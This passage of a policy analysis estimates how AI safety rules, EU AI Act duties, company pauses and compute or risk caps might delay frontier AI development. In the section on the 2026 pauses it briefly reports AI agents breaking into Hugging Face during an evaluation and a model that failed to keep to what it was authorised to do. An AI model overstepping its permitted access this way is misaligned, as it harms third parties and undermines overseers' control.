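Each of these studies resembles some class of safety rule, but each also differs from it in a way that affects the estimate.

| Safety rule | Closest study | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Extra duties above a revenue or compute threshold | French firms near 50 employees | The leading AI developers are already far above the revenue threshold |
| Approval before release | Stern on medical devices | AI developers can use a model internally while they wait |
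| Authorisation to develop | The 1962 drug amendments, which also gave the regulator control over human trials | A drug trial takes years, while a new AI model takes months |
| Disclosure and data duties | Apps after the GDPR | Most app developers were tiny and could simply leave |
| Limits on compute | Stem-cell funding | Scientists could replace federal money, while a limit on compute may cover every source |
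| Audit fees and testing costs | Tax credits for research | Tax credits lower costs and don't make anyone wait |

The French result suggests that a developer just below the revenue threshold in New York's RAISE Act might innovate less. That would slow the frontier only if the developer were close to leading it. A threshold set in computing operations could instead lead developers to train just below it and look for methods that need less compute.

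The small number of frontier AI developers is another problem. An average over 182,000 French companies or 4.1 million apps can be quite precise and still reveal little about an industry with five to ten leading developers, where the date of a new capability depends on when the first of them reaches it.

Legal advice also takes up a much larger share of a hobbyist's budget than of a frontier developer's. It can cost a hobbyist with one app more than the app will ever earn, so a modest rule can halve the number of new products, but it is a negligible part of a frontier developer's spending. The GDPR figures are therefore a poor guide to how disclosure duties would affect the largest AI companies, though they may be more informative about small companies that build products on frontier models, if a rule covered them.

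The studies also count patents, papers or products, while a slowdown estimate is in months. One way to convert counts into months is to assume that a capability requires a fixed number of innovations. If the yearly number falls by a fraction f, the slowdown factor is 1/(1 − f). With the French loss of 5.7%, a capability four years away arrives about three months late. The 47.2% fall in new apps would give a factor of 1.9, but the conversion makes no sense here because developers can launch one app without waiting for another. Halving the number of new apps reduces users' choice, but it doesn't show how long any one app took to build. Counts can also mislead when a few innovations account for most of the value.

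The growth of research inputs changes the estimated delay even more. Losing 2% of research sets an industry back by about five months if its research budget grows by 5% a year, but sets a frontier developer back by only 4.5 days if its compute grows fivefold a year. The French 5.7%, treated as a one-off loss of research compute, would delay that developer by about two weeks instead of three months. Applying a percentage from a slow-growing industry to AI can therefore exaggerate the delay many times over, if AI developers' compute keeps growing at its recent rate.

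Seven extra months of regulatory review is a modest addition to the many years it takes to develop a medical device, but it is longer than a full development cycle for a company that finishes a new AI model every six months. If the company couldn't start its next model until the review ended, the same wait would more than double the length of each cycle. American stem-cell researchers took two or three years to adapt by finding new funders and foreign partners. In that time, a frontier AI developer on a six-month cycle would normally finish four to six models.

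## What AI laws and company pauses have shown

There is now a little direct evidence from AI, which avoids the problems of using estimates from slower industries. The EU has a law that covers frontier models, and in the summer and autumn of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their own work for safety reasons. Both kinds of evidence are very recent, and neither comes from anything like a controlled experiment.

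### The AI Act's short record

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, with extra time for models already on the market. All of these developers must document their models. Those whose models could cause large-scale harm must also run adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), a news report in Arabic.

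The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties, including through fines, a year later, on 2 August 2026. In late August it asked companies about their safety and security measures, and by 11 October it was reviewing replies from more than 30 of them, some of them Chinese. Arab48 notes that the questions don't imply that anyone broke the law. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

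Most early studies have little data from after the law became binding, so they test whether people changed their behaviour because they expected it.

### Two per cent of the research gap

*Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026), a London School of Economics discussion paper, attributes roughly 2% of the gap in research intensity between the EU and the United States to the strictness of regulation. Research intensity is spending on research and development as a share of GDP, and in 2023 it was 1.40 percentage points higher in the United States.

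The 2% comes from a regression on 33 countries between 2005 and 2023, before the EU adopted the AI Act, so it does not measure the Act's effect. Tomić and Dragičević measure strictness with an OECD index of product-market regulation, which concerns general obstacles to competition. Their exact estimate is 1.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.0% to 9.7%. At the 2023 gap, the top of that interval would be worth about 0.14% of GDP, or 6% of what the EU spends on research. That would be similar to the 5.7% loss of innovation that Aghion and colleagues estimated for French labour rules, so the regression can't exclude a moderate effect even for regulation in general. The shares for the six factors in the regression add up to about 155% because the factors overlap.

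To assess the AI Act's effect, Tomić and Dragičević counted applications to the European Patent Office in the main classes for AI methods and compared the yearly average for 2016–2020 with 2021. Applications from the EU grew by 98%, those from the United States by 79% and those from the rest of the world by 102%. Tomić and Dragičević conclude that the Act, together with the public funding that came with it, encouraged AI innovation.

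One year of data is weak support for that conclusion. In 2021 the Act was still a proposal, and much of the research behind that year's applications must have begun before the proposal was public. The effects of funding and regulation also can't be separated, as the authors acknowledge, because the two rose almost together.

They also tried a stricter comparison, a synthetic control. They built an artificial EU from a weighted mix of the United States, Britain, South Korea and Switzerland, chosen so that its AI patenting matched the real EU's before the proposal. Afterwards, the real EU was 3.8 percentage points ahead. But they then repeated the exercise for each of the 11 comparison countries, none of which had proposed the Act, and the EU's result ranked only seventh of 12, so the gap could easily be chance.

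The paper gives good reason to doubt that regulation explains most of Europe's shortfall in research spending, but it provides almost no evidence about how the AI Act affected AI development.

### Medical devices, adoption and start-ups

In *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access*, Graham and Nur Akcan (2026) looked for a change in medical AI after the Act was announced. They used four public sources to track approvals of AI-enabled devices, patent filings and venture capital for healthcare start-ups over six years. They found no sustained, statistically significant change in any source except the OECD data, where average values differed between EU and non-EU countries.

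This is evidence against the prediction that the announcement alone would drive medical AI out of Europe. It can't show what the rules themselves will do, since those for AI in regulated products won't apply until 2028. A statistically insignificant result also doesn't rule out a modest effect, especially with so few years of data.

*AI in Business* (Ion, 2025), a master's thesis at Central European University, estimates a much larger effect. It compares business adoption of AI in France, which is subject to the EU AI Act, with adoption in the United Kingdom, which is not. It estimates that adoption in France was 35 percentage points lower after the Act than it would otherwise have been. The p-value is 0.089, so the estimate is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

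The estimate is not credible as a measure of the Act's effect. Ion quotes official statistics showing that only 15% of British businesses used AI in September 2024, and a 35-point fall would be more than twice that rate. Her adoption figures come from a dataset that an analyst compiled from various sources and posted on Kaggle, a data-sharing site. The only year they cover after the policy is 2024, before the duties for general-purpose models began. In the raw data, French adoption rose that year while British adoption fell, and the estimated effect becomes negative only after she adds control variables. Ion asks readers to treat the result with caution.

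In surveys, small companies also report harm from regulation. Semafor's *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* (2025) describes a survey in which a third of European developers at small technology companies had removed or downgraded features to comply with rules, while 60% had not. The App Association, an industry group, commissioned surveys of more than 1,000 small technology firms and claims that European rules slow the firms' access to frontier models and delay their products. Such surveys can show which duties cause trouble, but they are weaker evidence of how much time companies lose, because respondents know the question's purpose and nobody observes what they would have launched without the rules.

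A fall in the number of start-ups would be hard to interpret for a different reason. The Act was announced about a year and a half before ChatGPT was released, and the investment boom that followed the release centred on the United States. Europe would probably have created fewer AI companies than America in those years regardless of its laws.

Even excellent studies of these outcomes would provide little evidence about the pace of frontier AI. Most start-ups build products on models that someone else trained, so Europe could lose many of them without any delay to the next frontier model. Medical devices that read scans are narrow products with their own regulators and timetables. Patents are closer to research, but a frontier developer can keep a training method secret instead of patenting it.

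Comparing Europe with America is also flawed for frontier AI because the EU's AI Act applies to American developers that offer their models in the EU. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed the EU's voluntary code for complying with it. If the Act slowed these companies, a study that used the United States as a comparison group unaffected by the Act would miss the slowdown.

### Models that reached Europe late

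The best data on frontier models concern their release. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Relative to the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta did so most often, with about 26% of its releases in the EU. In 2024, Meta said it would not offer its future multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text, in the EU.

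The researchers used public sources to judge the most likely reason in each of the 68 cases. They tentatively attribute 56 to regulation, especially data protection law and its limits on training with personal data. Nine cases had other main causes, such as a shortage of compute or missing language support. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything, but their data cover only ten months of its duties for general-purpose models and none of the enforcement period. They cautioned that enforcement could create new barriers, according to MLex, a regulatory news service.

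Companies' public statements are an imperfect guide to their motives. A company that wants looser rules has a reason to blame regulation for a delay it would have needed anyway, and one negotiating with a regulator may prefer to say nothing.

The delays also rarely affected the best model available. In the UK, the model at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index never arrived late. In the EU, this happened once, with Claude 3 Opus, whose web app reached Europeans 71 days after Americans. European developers could still use the model through Anthropic's API from the first day. The wait barely slowed AI development, because Anthropic's own researchers already had the model.

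Delays have become less common. In the first five months of 2026, the companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in the EU or the UK. They restricted some models to selected organisations worldwide, and American export controls led Anthropic to withdraw others. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported a three-month wait in September, but European regulation was only one possible cause. GovAI's researchers think American national security concerns may now be the greater barrier.

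The AI Act could still delay development itself. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover models a company never releases to the public. If regulators take that view, a developer might have to assess a model before using it internally. A dataset of release dates would not show this delay, because every country would get the next model equally late. To find it, researchers would need to know when training finished, when internal use began and what the company was waiting for in between.

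### The pauses of 2026

Company pauses are the closest available evidence on stopped development. The first came after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success.) OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

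The two-week halt covered training that prepared models for deployment, so it may not have delayed more basic research. The hold on the largest run is more relevant to frontier development. OpenAI discovered the likely role of its agents on 20 July, according to its technical report on the incident. The hold delayed the run by 39 days if it would otherwise have started that day, but by at most a few days if it would have started in late August anyway. Without the planned start date, the delay could be anywhere in that range. Work that researchers did during the hold may also have made the run better or shorter.

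The public may also not have seen the delayed model. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after the hold ended, which is too soon for a very large run to have contributed much to it. Someone who looked only at that launch could conclude that the hold had no effect.

Anthropic's pause was narrower. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company said it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. An environment is the simulated setting, such as a computer network, in which a model practises. If the pause lasted four weeks and affected a fifth of the training that mattered for the next model, a first guess at the delay would be a fifth of 28 days, or between five and six days. Both inputs are invented, and a real estimate would need figures from the company. There could be almost no delay if developers switched to safer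 environments, or a longer one if all the other work depended on the paused training.

OpenAI's September pause, which followed a further incident during training, was broader. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would stop other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models with tools, and would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Stopping internal use could slow the next model even if training continued. OpenAI set a condition for ending the pause but no length, so the delay cannot be calculated from the announcement.

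Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Because the model already existed, the decision mainly delayed its release. It would also delay development if OpenAI kept the model from its own researchers or had to repeat months of training to fix it.

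These episodes show that a frontier developer can stop large parts of its training and restart within weeks, so a legal pause of that length would be technically feasible. The episodes are a poor basis for estimating how much delay such a law would cause, because the companies chose what to stop and when. They could leave the most valuable work running and pause when researchers had other things to do. A law that set the date and scope in advance might be more disruptive. But developers could prepare for a known date, whereas in July OpenAI had to investigate an attack by its own agents, which would have taken up its engineers' time with or without a pause.

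A legally required pause that covered every leading developer could delay the global frontier more than a voluntary pause of the same length, because rivals would have to stop too.

AI law was also already in place when the companies paused. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, points out that the EU had already made much of what Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was proposing into law in August 2025. Whether the prospect of enforcement influenced the pauses is unknown. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026 and OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August, so a simple before-and-after study could wrongly attribute to the AI Act a slowdown that began with the attack on Hugging Face.

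### How large a slowdown would have to be to show

The Epoch Capabilities Index tracks the best models over several years, so it could in principle show whether a safety rule had slightly slowed frontier AI. According to Epoch AI, the top score has recently risen by about 15 points a year. A rule that slowed progress by 1% would leave the top score about 0.15 points lower after one year than it would otherwise have been.

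A gap that small would be undetectable in the scores. Epoch AI estimates them all together, so new test results can change the scores of older models, and re-estimation alone can move a recent score by up to one point, which is 24 days of progress at the current rate. The lost progress would exceed one point only if a rule slowed development by more than 6.7% for one year, 3.3% for two years or 1.7% for four.

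The table converts some of the burdens from earlier sections into index points, assuming that the index would otherwise rise by 15 points a year and that any delay in development delays the index by the same amount of time.

| Burden | Points behind after 1 year | Points behind after 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% higher cost, a single delay of 4–5 days | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| One two-week pause of all development | 0.6 | 0.6 |
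| Every round of research takes 2% longer | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 30-day review that blocks the next training run | 2.1 | 8.6 |
| Growth of capability halved | 7.5 | 30 |

A slowdown has to make a difference of more than one point to be detected, and even that may not be enough, because models also scatter around the trend. A developer may release a strong model early or a disappointing one late. Suppose a new record comes about every ten weeks and typically lies one point above or below the trend. A standard statistical test would then have an 80% chance of detecting a slowdown of about 22% with one year of data after the rule, 9% with two years and 3.4% with four. A single delay, with no change in the pace afterwards, would have to last about four weeks to be detectable in the first year.

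Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume the analyst knows what the trend would have been without the rule. Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, and no regulation or deregulation explains that change. Its estimates of the recent pace range from 14 to 15 points a year, a difference of about 7%, which is several times the effect most compliance estimates predict. Collecting more data after the rule takes effect doesn't remove the uncertainty about what would have happened without it.

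The index can still rule out very large effects. GPT-5, released in the month the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began, scored 150. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 about 13 months later, a rise of roughly 16 points a year. If the Act had halved the pace of frontier development in its first year, progress without it would have been about 32 points a year, twice the recent trend. Someone would very likely have noticed signs of such a large slowdown inside the companies. But the scores are compatible with a 5% slowdown, no slowdown, or a small speed-up.

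A developer's internal time records could show a 30-day wait for approval the first time it happened, whereas the index would need about a year and a half of data to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

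## Surveys and expert forecasts

When records can't show whether a rule has slowed development, analysts can ask people who might know. They can ask firms how the rule affects them, ask AI researchers for estimates to use in a model, or ask forecasters when a capability would arrive if a government adopted the rule.

### What firms report

*“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) draws on 15 interviews and a 15-person workshop held in September and October 2025 with companies and civil society groups affected by the EU's AI Act. The companies included the software firm SAP, the carmaker BMW and the online bank N26.

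Some companies said the Act was lengthening their development cycles. A small legal technology firm said its work always went through an extra round of compliance and legal review. The head of compliance at Tiplu, a medical software company, said managers feared further delays in bringing medical products to market. Other companies avoided products that the Act would class as high-risk.

Accounts like these can't be converted into an estimate of delay, because an extra round of review could take an afternoon or a month. Much of what the companies described was also preparation or worry, because the duties for high-risk systems had not yet taken effect, and the EU has since postponed them.

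The bank N26 estimated that about 90% of the Act's conformity assessment overlaps with German banking rules the bank already follows. If regulators accept its existing documents, the Act adds perhaps a tenth of the work it appears to require. If they want the same facts in a different format, the bank must repeat much of the work. A firm could honestly report either amount of work as the burden of the Act.

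Firms also have a reason to exaggerate. During the interviews, the European Commission was preparing a proposal, published on 19 November 2025, to simplify its digital laws. A company that described a heavy burden might get looser rules and risked little, because nobody was going to check its records. The German AI Association, an industry group, supported the study and opened its networks to the researchers, which may have brought in firms with more complaints than average. One civil society interviewee accused businesses of helping to delay the Act's implementation and then using the delays as a reason to reopen the law.

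Statements that go against a firm's interest in looser rules deserve more weight. Empion, a recruitment technology company, told Hacker and colleagues that the requirements were "by no means unfeasible" and that it already considered such documentation good engineering practice. But Empion sells to customers who worry about compliance, so it also benefits from seeming well prepared.

Earlier surveys of start-ups have the same weakness. In 2022, before the EU had agreed on the text of the Act, Germany's appliedAI initiative surveyed 113 European AI start-ups. Half expected the Act to slow AI innovation in Europe, and 16% were considering giving up AI development or leaving the EU. Those figures measure how worried the start-ups were about a draft, not how many later left.

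In a 2019 experiment, Lee, Larsen, Webb and Cuéllar randomly assigned more than a thousand American managers to read different information about possible AI regulation, or to a comparison group that read none, and then asked about their plans. Managers who had read about regulation reported weaker intentions to adopt AI. They gave more weight to ethical issues such as safety and bias, and they wanted to spend more on AI strategy and less on training staff and buying AI products.

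The managers were randomly assigned what to read, so the information probably caused the difference in their answers. But they were only stating plans, right after being reminded of regulation, and they may have acted differently once they had a budget to spend. The experiment also covers firms that use AI rather than frontier developers.

Surveys of AI developers would be more useful if companies had to give forecasts that could be checked later. Before a rule took effect, each developer could state how many days it expected each review to add, and an auditor could later compare the estimate with the company's records. If developers predicted 20 days and the records showed five, analysts would have some basis for dividing the next prediction by four.

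### Experts' estimates inside the models

AI researchers are better placed than most firms to say how much their work depends on computing power, and the AI Futures Project polled them on this for its model of AI research. Based on these surveys and interviews, the project assumes that ten times as much experimental compute raises research effort about 2.5-fold, an elasticity of 0.4, and that a tenfold cut lowers effort by the same factor.

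The table shows how much the results depend on that answer. The second column uses the slowdown formula for a tenfold cut in all research compute, with b equal to 1, so the slowdown is the square root of ten times the researchers' answer. The third column gives the growth in research effort that hiring alone would sustain if experimental compute were frozen, using rough growth rates that one of the model's developers projects for the next few years.

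| Gain in research effort from ten times the experimental compute | Slowdown after a tenfold cut | Growth in research effort that remains after a freeze |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 3.9 times | 48% |
| 2.5-fold (the developers' estimate) | 5.0 times | 29% |
| 4-fold | 6.3 times | 22% |

For a tenfold cut, the estimated slowdown rises with the square root of the researchers' answer, so an error in the poll produces a proportionally smaller error in the estimate. If the true answer were twice what researchers said, the slowdown would be 41% larger.

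METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) also relies on judgement, but it implies that research output depends more on compute. The values of its eight parameters (the AI Futures Model has 33) are educated guesses taken from other models and from asking around. If the level of automation is held fixed, the model's parameter ranges imply that a tenfold cut in compute would reduce research output by a factor of 3.3 to 7.6. Putting those factors into the slowdown formula gives 5.8 to 8.7 instead of 5.0.

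METR finds that the relative importance of labour and compute hardly changes its forecast of when AI will automate research, because both grow quickly in the model. But if a rule stopped compute from growing while labour kept growing, their relative importance would largely determine how much progress remained, and so can be crucial for predicting how much the rule would delay automation.

Even the forecast without regulation depends on guesses. The AI Futures Model includes a parameter for whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. METR reports that changing this parameter can move the date when AI fully automates coding from 2028 to 2049.

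Polls on related questions have been very small, and their answers vary widely. In late 2024, four frontier AI researchers estimated how much AI was speeding up progress, and their median answer was a factor of 1.15. The AI Futures Project asked 12 people how much the best researchers' judgement differs from that of ordinary ones, and advised taking the results "with a huge grain of salt". The researchers Forethought interviewed thought abundant AI labour might make progress two to 20 times faster. The AI Futures Model has a 90% interval of roughly two to 200 times for a similar question about unlimited coding labour.

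Suppose researchers' answers typically differ from the average by a factor of two. The average of 12 answers would then be uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and the average of four by a factor of two or more. Asking more people would reduce this error, but it would not reduce an error they all share. Frontier researchers have spent their careers with growing amounts of compute, so few are likely to have seen what happens when a leading company loses 90% of it.

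Researchers can also misjudge what they have experienced. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* notes a METR study in which people systematically overestimated how much AI assistance sped up their work. METR therefore suggests estimating the effect of AI from randomised trials and records of how people use coding agents, as well as by asking employees. Cunningham and colleagues propose a trial that would give each research team a random amount of labour and compute, which could similarly be used to estimate the effect of compute. But a trial lasting only a few weeks would probably overstate the effect of a permanent cut in compute, because the teams would have no time to develop methods that need less of it.

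### Forecasts conditional on a rule

A forecaster can predict the outcome directly instead of estimating the parts of a model. A conditional forecast gives the date or probability of an event if something else happens first. To estimate a delay, an analyst might ask when AI will complete month-long tasks if Congress passes a licensing law by 2028 and when it will do so if Congress does not, then subtract the second date from the first.

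In a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) surveyed eight experts and ten superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. One question was whether growth in effective compute would speed up threefold by 2029. The experts' median probability was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Participants also gave forecasts conditional on AI models' test results, but not on laws, so the study doesn't provide an estimate of regulatory delay.

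Even if forecasters answered the licensing question perfectly, the difference between the two dates could be badly misleading. Suppose AI is equally likely to be advancing quickly or slowly. Without a rule, a capability would arrive in four years if progress is fast and 12 years if it is slow, and a rule would add one year in either case. Legislators are more likely to act when AI is advancing quickly, so they have an 80% chance of passing the rule if progress is fast and a 20% chance if it is slow.

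| | Fast progress | Slow progress | Correct conditional forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the rule passes | 80% | 20% | |
| Arrival with the rule | 5 years | 13 years | 6.6 years |
| Arrival without the rule | 4 years | 12 years | 10.4 years |

Each forecast is an average of the arrival times under fast and slow progress, weighted by how likely each is given whether the rule passed. If it passed, progress is probably fast, so the average is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 13 = 6.6 years. If it did not, progress is probably slow, and the average is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 12 = 10.4 years. The forecast with the rule is therefore 3.8 years earlier, even though the rule always delays the capability by a year. Both forecasts are correct, but the difference between them is not the effect of the rule.

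The bias can also go the other way. A serious accident could lead legislators to pass a rule and companies to pause on their own. Forecasters would then rightly expect slower progress if the rule passed, but an analyst who attributed all of the slowdown to the rule would overestimate the delay it caused.

One remedy is to add the pace of progress to the condition. Forecasters could give separate dates depending on whether the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by at least 15 points in the year before the vote. In the example, comparing the two outcomes of the vote under fast progress gives the correct delay of one year. This method controls only for the influences named in the condition, so a question about a rule passed after an accident would also need to specify the accident.

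Another option is to ask forecasters when the capability would arrive if a bill passed by one vote, and when it would arrive if the bill failed by one vote. Circumstances should be almost the same in both cases, so most of the difference between the two forecasts would come from the rule. The analyst could also ask how much later the capability would arrive if the rule were imposed on the world as it is. That is the right question, but nobody can score the answer, because we can only observe what happens with the rule or without it, not both.

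### How well forecasters have done

The wording of a survey question can change a forecast by more than any plausible delay from regulation. In a 2023 survey, the median date AI researchers gave for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, but their median date for the full automation of all occupations was 2116. The second should follow soon after the first, since most occupations consist of tasks. Answers also depended on whether researchers estimated the probability of a milestone by a given year or the year by which it would reach a given probability.

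The format of the answer can matter even more. In another 2023 survey, the FRI asked about human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when it asked for a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when it asked for odds and gave examples of rare events such as lightning strikes. A survey about delay should ask the same question in more than one way, for example once as a number of months and once as two dates, with and without the rule. If the two versions imply very different delays, neither is reliable.

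Expert panels have also tended to expect too little progress. The FRI said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating the pace of AI. Forecasts from models based on expert judgement have also been too slow. Tom Davidson's model of AI takeoff originally predicted artificial general intelligence in 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected, and according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, updating the inputs moves the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

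But forecasts can also be too early. During 2025, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast for full automation of coding three to five years later, mainly because it corrected its model rather than because progress was disappointing. About two of those years came from reducing the assumed effect of AI on research before full automation, partly because the earlier version had not properly allowed for ideas getting harder to find.

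Short-run accuracy doesn't yet show which forecasters to trust about later dates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as others at predicting progress in 2025. People with longer timelines tended to expect slower gains on benchmarks, but Epoch AI notes that they don't have to. Someone might expect scores to rise quickly and still think human-level AI is decades away if they think benchmarks don't measure much of what it would require.

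A panel that underestimates the pace of AI development will usually overestimate the delay from a rule that multiplies development time by a fixed slowdown factor. Suppose the factor is 1.5 and the panel expects a capability in 20 years without the rule. The panel would predict a ten-year delay. If the capability would have arrived in five years without the rule, the delay would be two and a half years, even though the panel was right about the slowdown factor. Asking experts for the factor as well as the date would let analysts correct the delay estimate if the forecast date proves wrong.

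## Scenario studies of specific pacing rules

A scenario study describes what would follow from a set of assumptions and, unlike a forecast, doesn't have to estimate how likely that outcome is. Readers can accept its reasoning without believing the assumptions. The AI Futures Project, for example, calls its *AI 2040: Plan A* "a recommendation, not a prediction". Scenarios are useful for studying pacing rules because no government has adopted such a rule yet, so there are no records of how one worked. But the delay in a scenario depends on its assumptions and means little without them.

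### Krishnan's 1,024 worlds

A few assumptions can produce a great many scenarios. In his reply to Scott Alexander in Strange Loop Canon, Rohit Krishnan listed five uncertain factors: how fast AI takes off, how hard alignment is (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend), how capability is distributed among companies, how much regulation slows their work, and how long China needs to catch up. If each factor can take four values, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible scenarios. Krishnan thinks there could be a dozen more factors, which would bring the total to about 17 billion scenarios.

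Krishnan asked the AI model Claude to simulate the 1,024 worlds and choose the probabilities itself. He doesn't claim the result is accurate, and it would be very hard to check. If the five factors were independent, Claude would have needed 15 probabilities, three for each factor. But he points out that a change in one factor might affect another. For instance, a rule that slows American companies also gives Chinese companies less to copy. With no restriction on how the factors interact, a full description needs 1,023 separate probabilities, and nobody has evidence for more than a handful of them.

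Krishnan also drew a decision tree showing that how much a given delay matters depends on the scenario. If AI can improve itself and China is close behind, every month of delay matters. If the United States has a lasting advantage in computing power, he thinks a six-month delay might be fine. Studies of pacing rules avoid most of this branching by fixing one scenario, with one takeoff speed and one level of danger, and changing only the rule.

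### The AI Futures Project's four options

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed four ways to pace American developers. It suggests starting with the simplest and moving towards those that would work better but are harder to run.

The simplest is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including models that companies use only internally. The group sees this as a stopgap until the government has rules under which training can resume.

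The next rules are compute floors, which would require a company to use at least 70% of its compute for customers and at least 25% for published safety research. The publication requirement is meant to make the safety floor enforceable, since a regulator would struggle to tell safety research from capability research when much of the work is both. A company that had to publish its code and results would pay the full cost of any capability research it did with that compute but share the benefit with its competitors. However, researchers might avoid testing the company's real production methods if they had to reveal them. The group would therefore start the safety floor at about 5%, adjust the publication rules, and raise the floor later. A company could get around the customer floor by paying a customer to generate training data and send it back, so the group would ban developers from buying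 AI-generated data or training on customers' data.

Instead of the floors, the government could impose the nine-month lag on models used for research. Customers would then probably get each new model before the company's own researchers did. The group expects this lag to have the largest effect if AI is greatly speeding up AI research. People who doubt that AI will do so might accept the rule, since they would expect it to have little effect.

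The last option, and the group's best guess at the ideal, limits risk directly. Outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate each company's existential risk, the chance that its AI permanently disempowers humanity or kills everyone. Each company would have to keep this risk below a cap, for example 1% a month. The group admits that 1% is enormously high. For comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

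### How long each rule would delay takeoff

The group ran the floors and the lag through its AI Futures Model and charted the results. It describes the lag as allowing faster progress than the floors at low levels of capability and slower progress at high ones. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* has a simpler model of the same takeoff period, which starts when software engineering is fully automated. Its equations can give rough numbers for this comparison.

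As in his racing example, the period lasts 18 months when half of compute goes to capability research. Compute doubles every six months. The first half of the capability range takes 15 months and the second half only three, because better models speed up research.

The table applies the group's settings to Gan's equations, with each rule starting when takeoff begins. The calculations for the floors use the group's assumption that the published safety research helps capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, so the effective share for capability research is 10%.

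| Rule | Delay at the halfway point | Delay at the end | Time from halfway to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | none | 2.9 months |
| 12-month pause | 6.1 months | 5.2 months | 2.1 months |
| 70% and 25% floors | 9.4 months | 10.2 months | 3.7 months |
| Nine-month lag | 4.5 months | 7.6 months | 6.0 months |

These results match the group's description. The floors cause most of their delay early, when the models are weaker, and add less than a month to the final stretch. The lag causes less delay overall but doubles the length of that stretch. The group considers late delay more valuable, because the danger is greater by then and the models can do more to help with safety research.

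The pause has the least effect on the end date. The first advance after the pause comes a year late, but the company's stock of chips has quadrupled by then, so the company makes up more than half of the lost time. This assumes that the company keeps adding chips during the pause and can put half of them into capability research as soon as the pause ends. If the pause reduced chip orders, the final delay would be longer.

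Gan's own delays for these rules can't be used to test the comparison, because he tuned each rule to cause a 12-month delay so that he could compare their effects on risk. This required a lag of 21 months instead of nine and, for the floors, a 7.7% share for capability research.

The estimate for the floors also depends on the elasticity of research speed to compute, which Gan sets at 0.5. With 0.4 the delay is 9 months, and with 0.8 it is 12. The effect of publication matters about as much. If the published safety research did not help capabilities, the delay would be 15 months instead of 10.

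Milder limits have much less effect. In Gan's paper on racing companies, cutting the share for capability research from 50% to 25% lengthens takeoff from 18 to 22 months.

### Amodei's year or two

Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as hoping for "an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability". He believes this time could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to advance alignment.

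Amodei uses the figure of a year or two to describe what a slowdown might achieve, and does not estimate the effect of any particular rule. His plan begins with evaluators embedded at each company. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and governments would seek a global arrangement. The evaluators alone would cause little delay unless their findings could stop or slow the work. How long any delay lasted would depend mainly on limits that the companies have yet to set.

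Gan's equations give a rough estimate of how strict those limits would have to be. If the limits applied from the start of takeoff, a one-year delay would require every company to cut capability research from half of its compute to about 7.7%, and a two-year delay would require a cut to about 1.6%. The second year requires a much stricter limit because compute keeps growing while the limit is in force. A two-year delay would also outlast China's estimated catch-up time of about a year.

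An earlier slowdown could rely on milder limits, since it would have longer to work. But the AI Futures Project notes that starting early mostly delays the point when AI can automate software engineering, and lengthens takeoff itself by less. Its members disagree about whether aggressive pacing should begin now, but all favour beginning by the time of full automation, for which their median dates range from 2027 to 2030.

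### A risk cap with a deadline

A risk cap requires a company to slow down until its safety research has made the next model safe enough. The cap doesn't specify how much compute the company may use, so estimating the delay requires a different calculation. The delay depends on how much a given amount of safety research lowers the risk from later models (safety productivity), which nobody has measured.

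Gan asks whether a government could promise both a risk cap and a deadline without knowing safety productivity. In his example, no capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because 12 months represents the time China would take to catch up.

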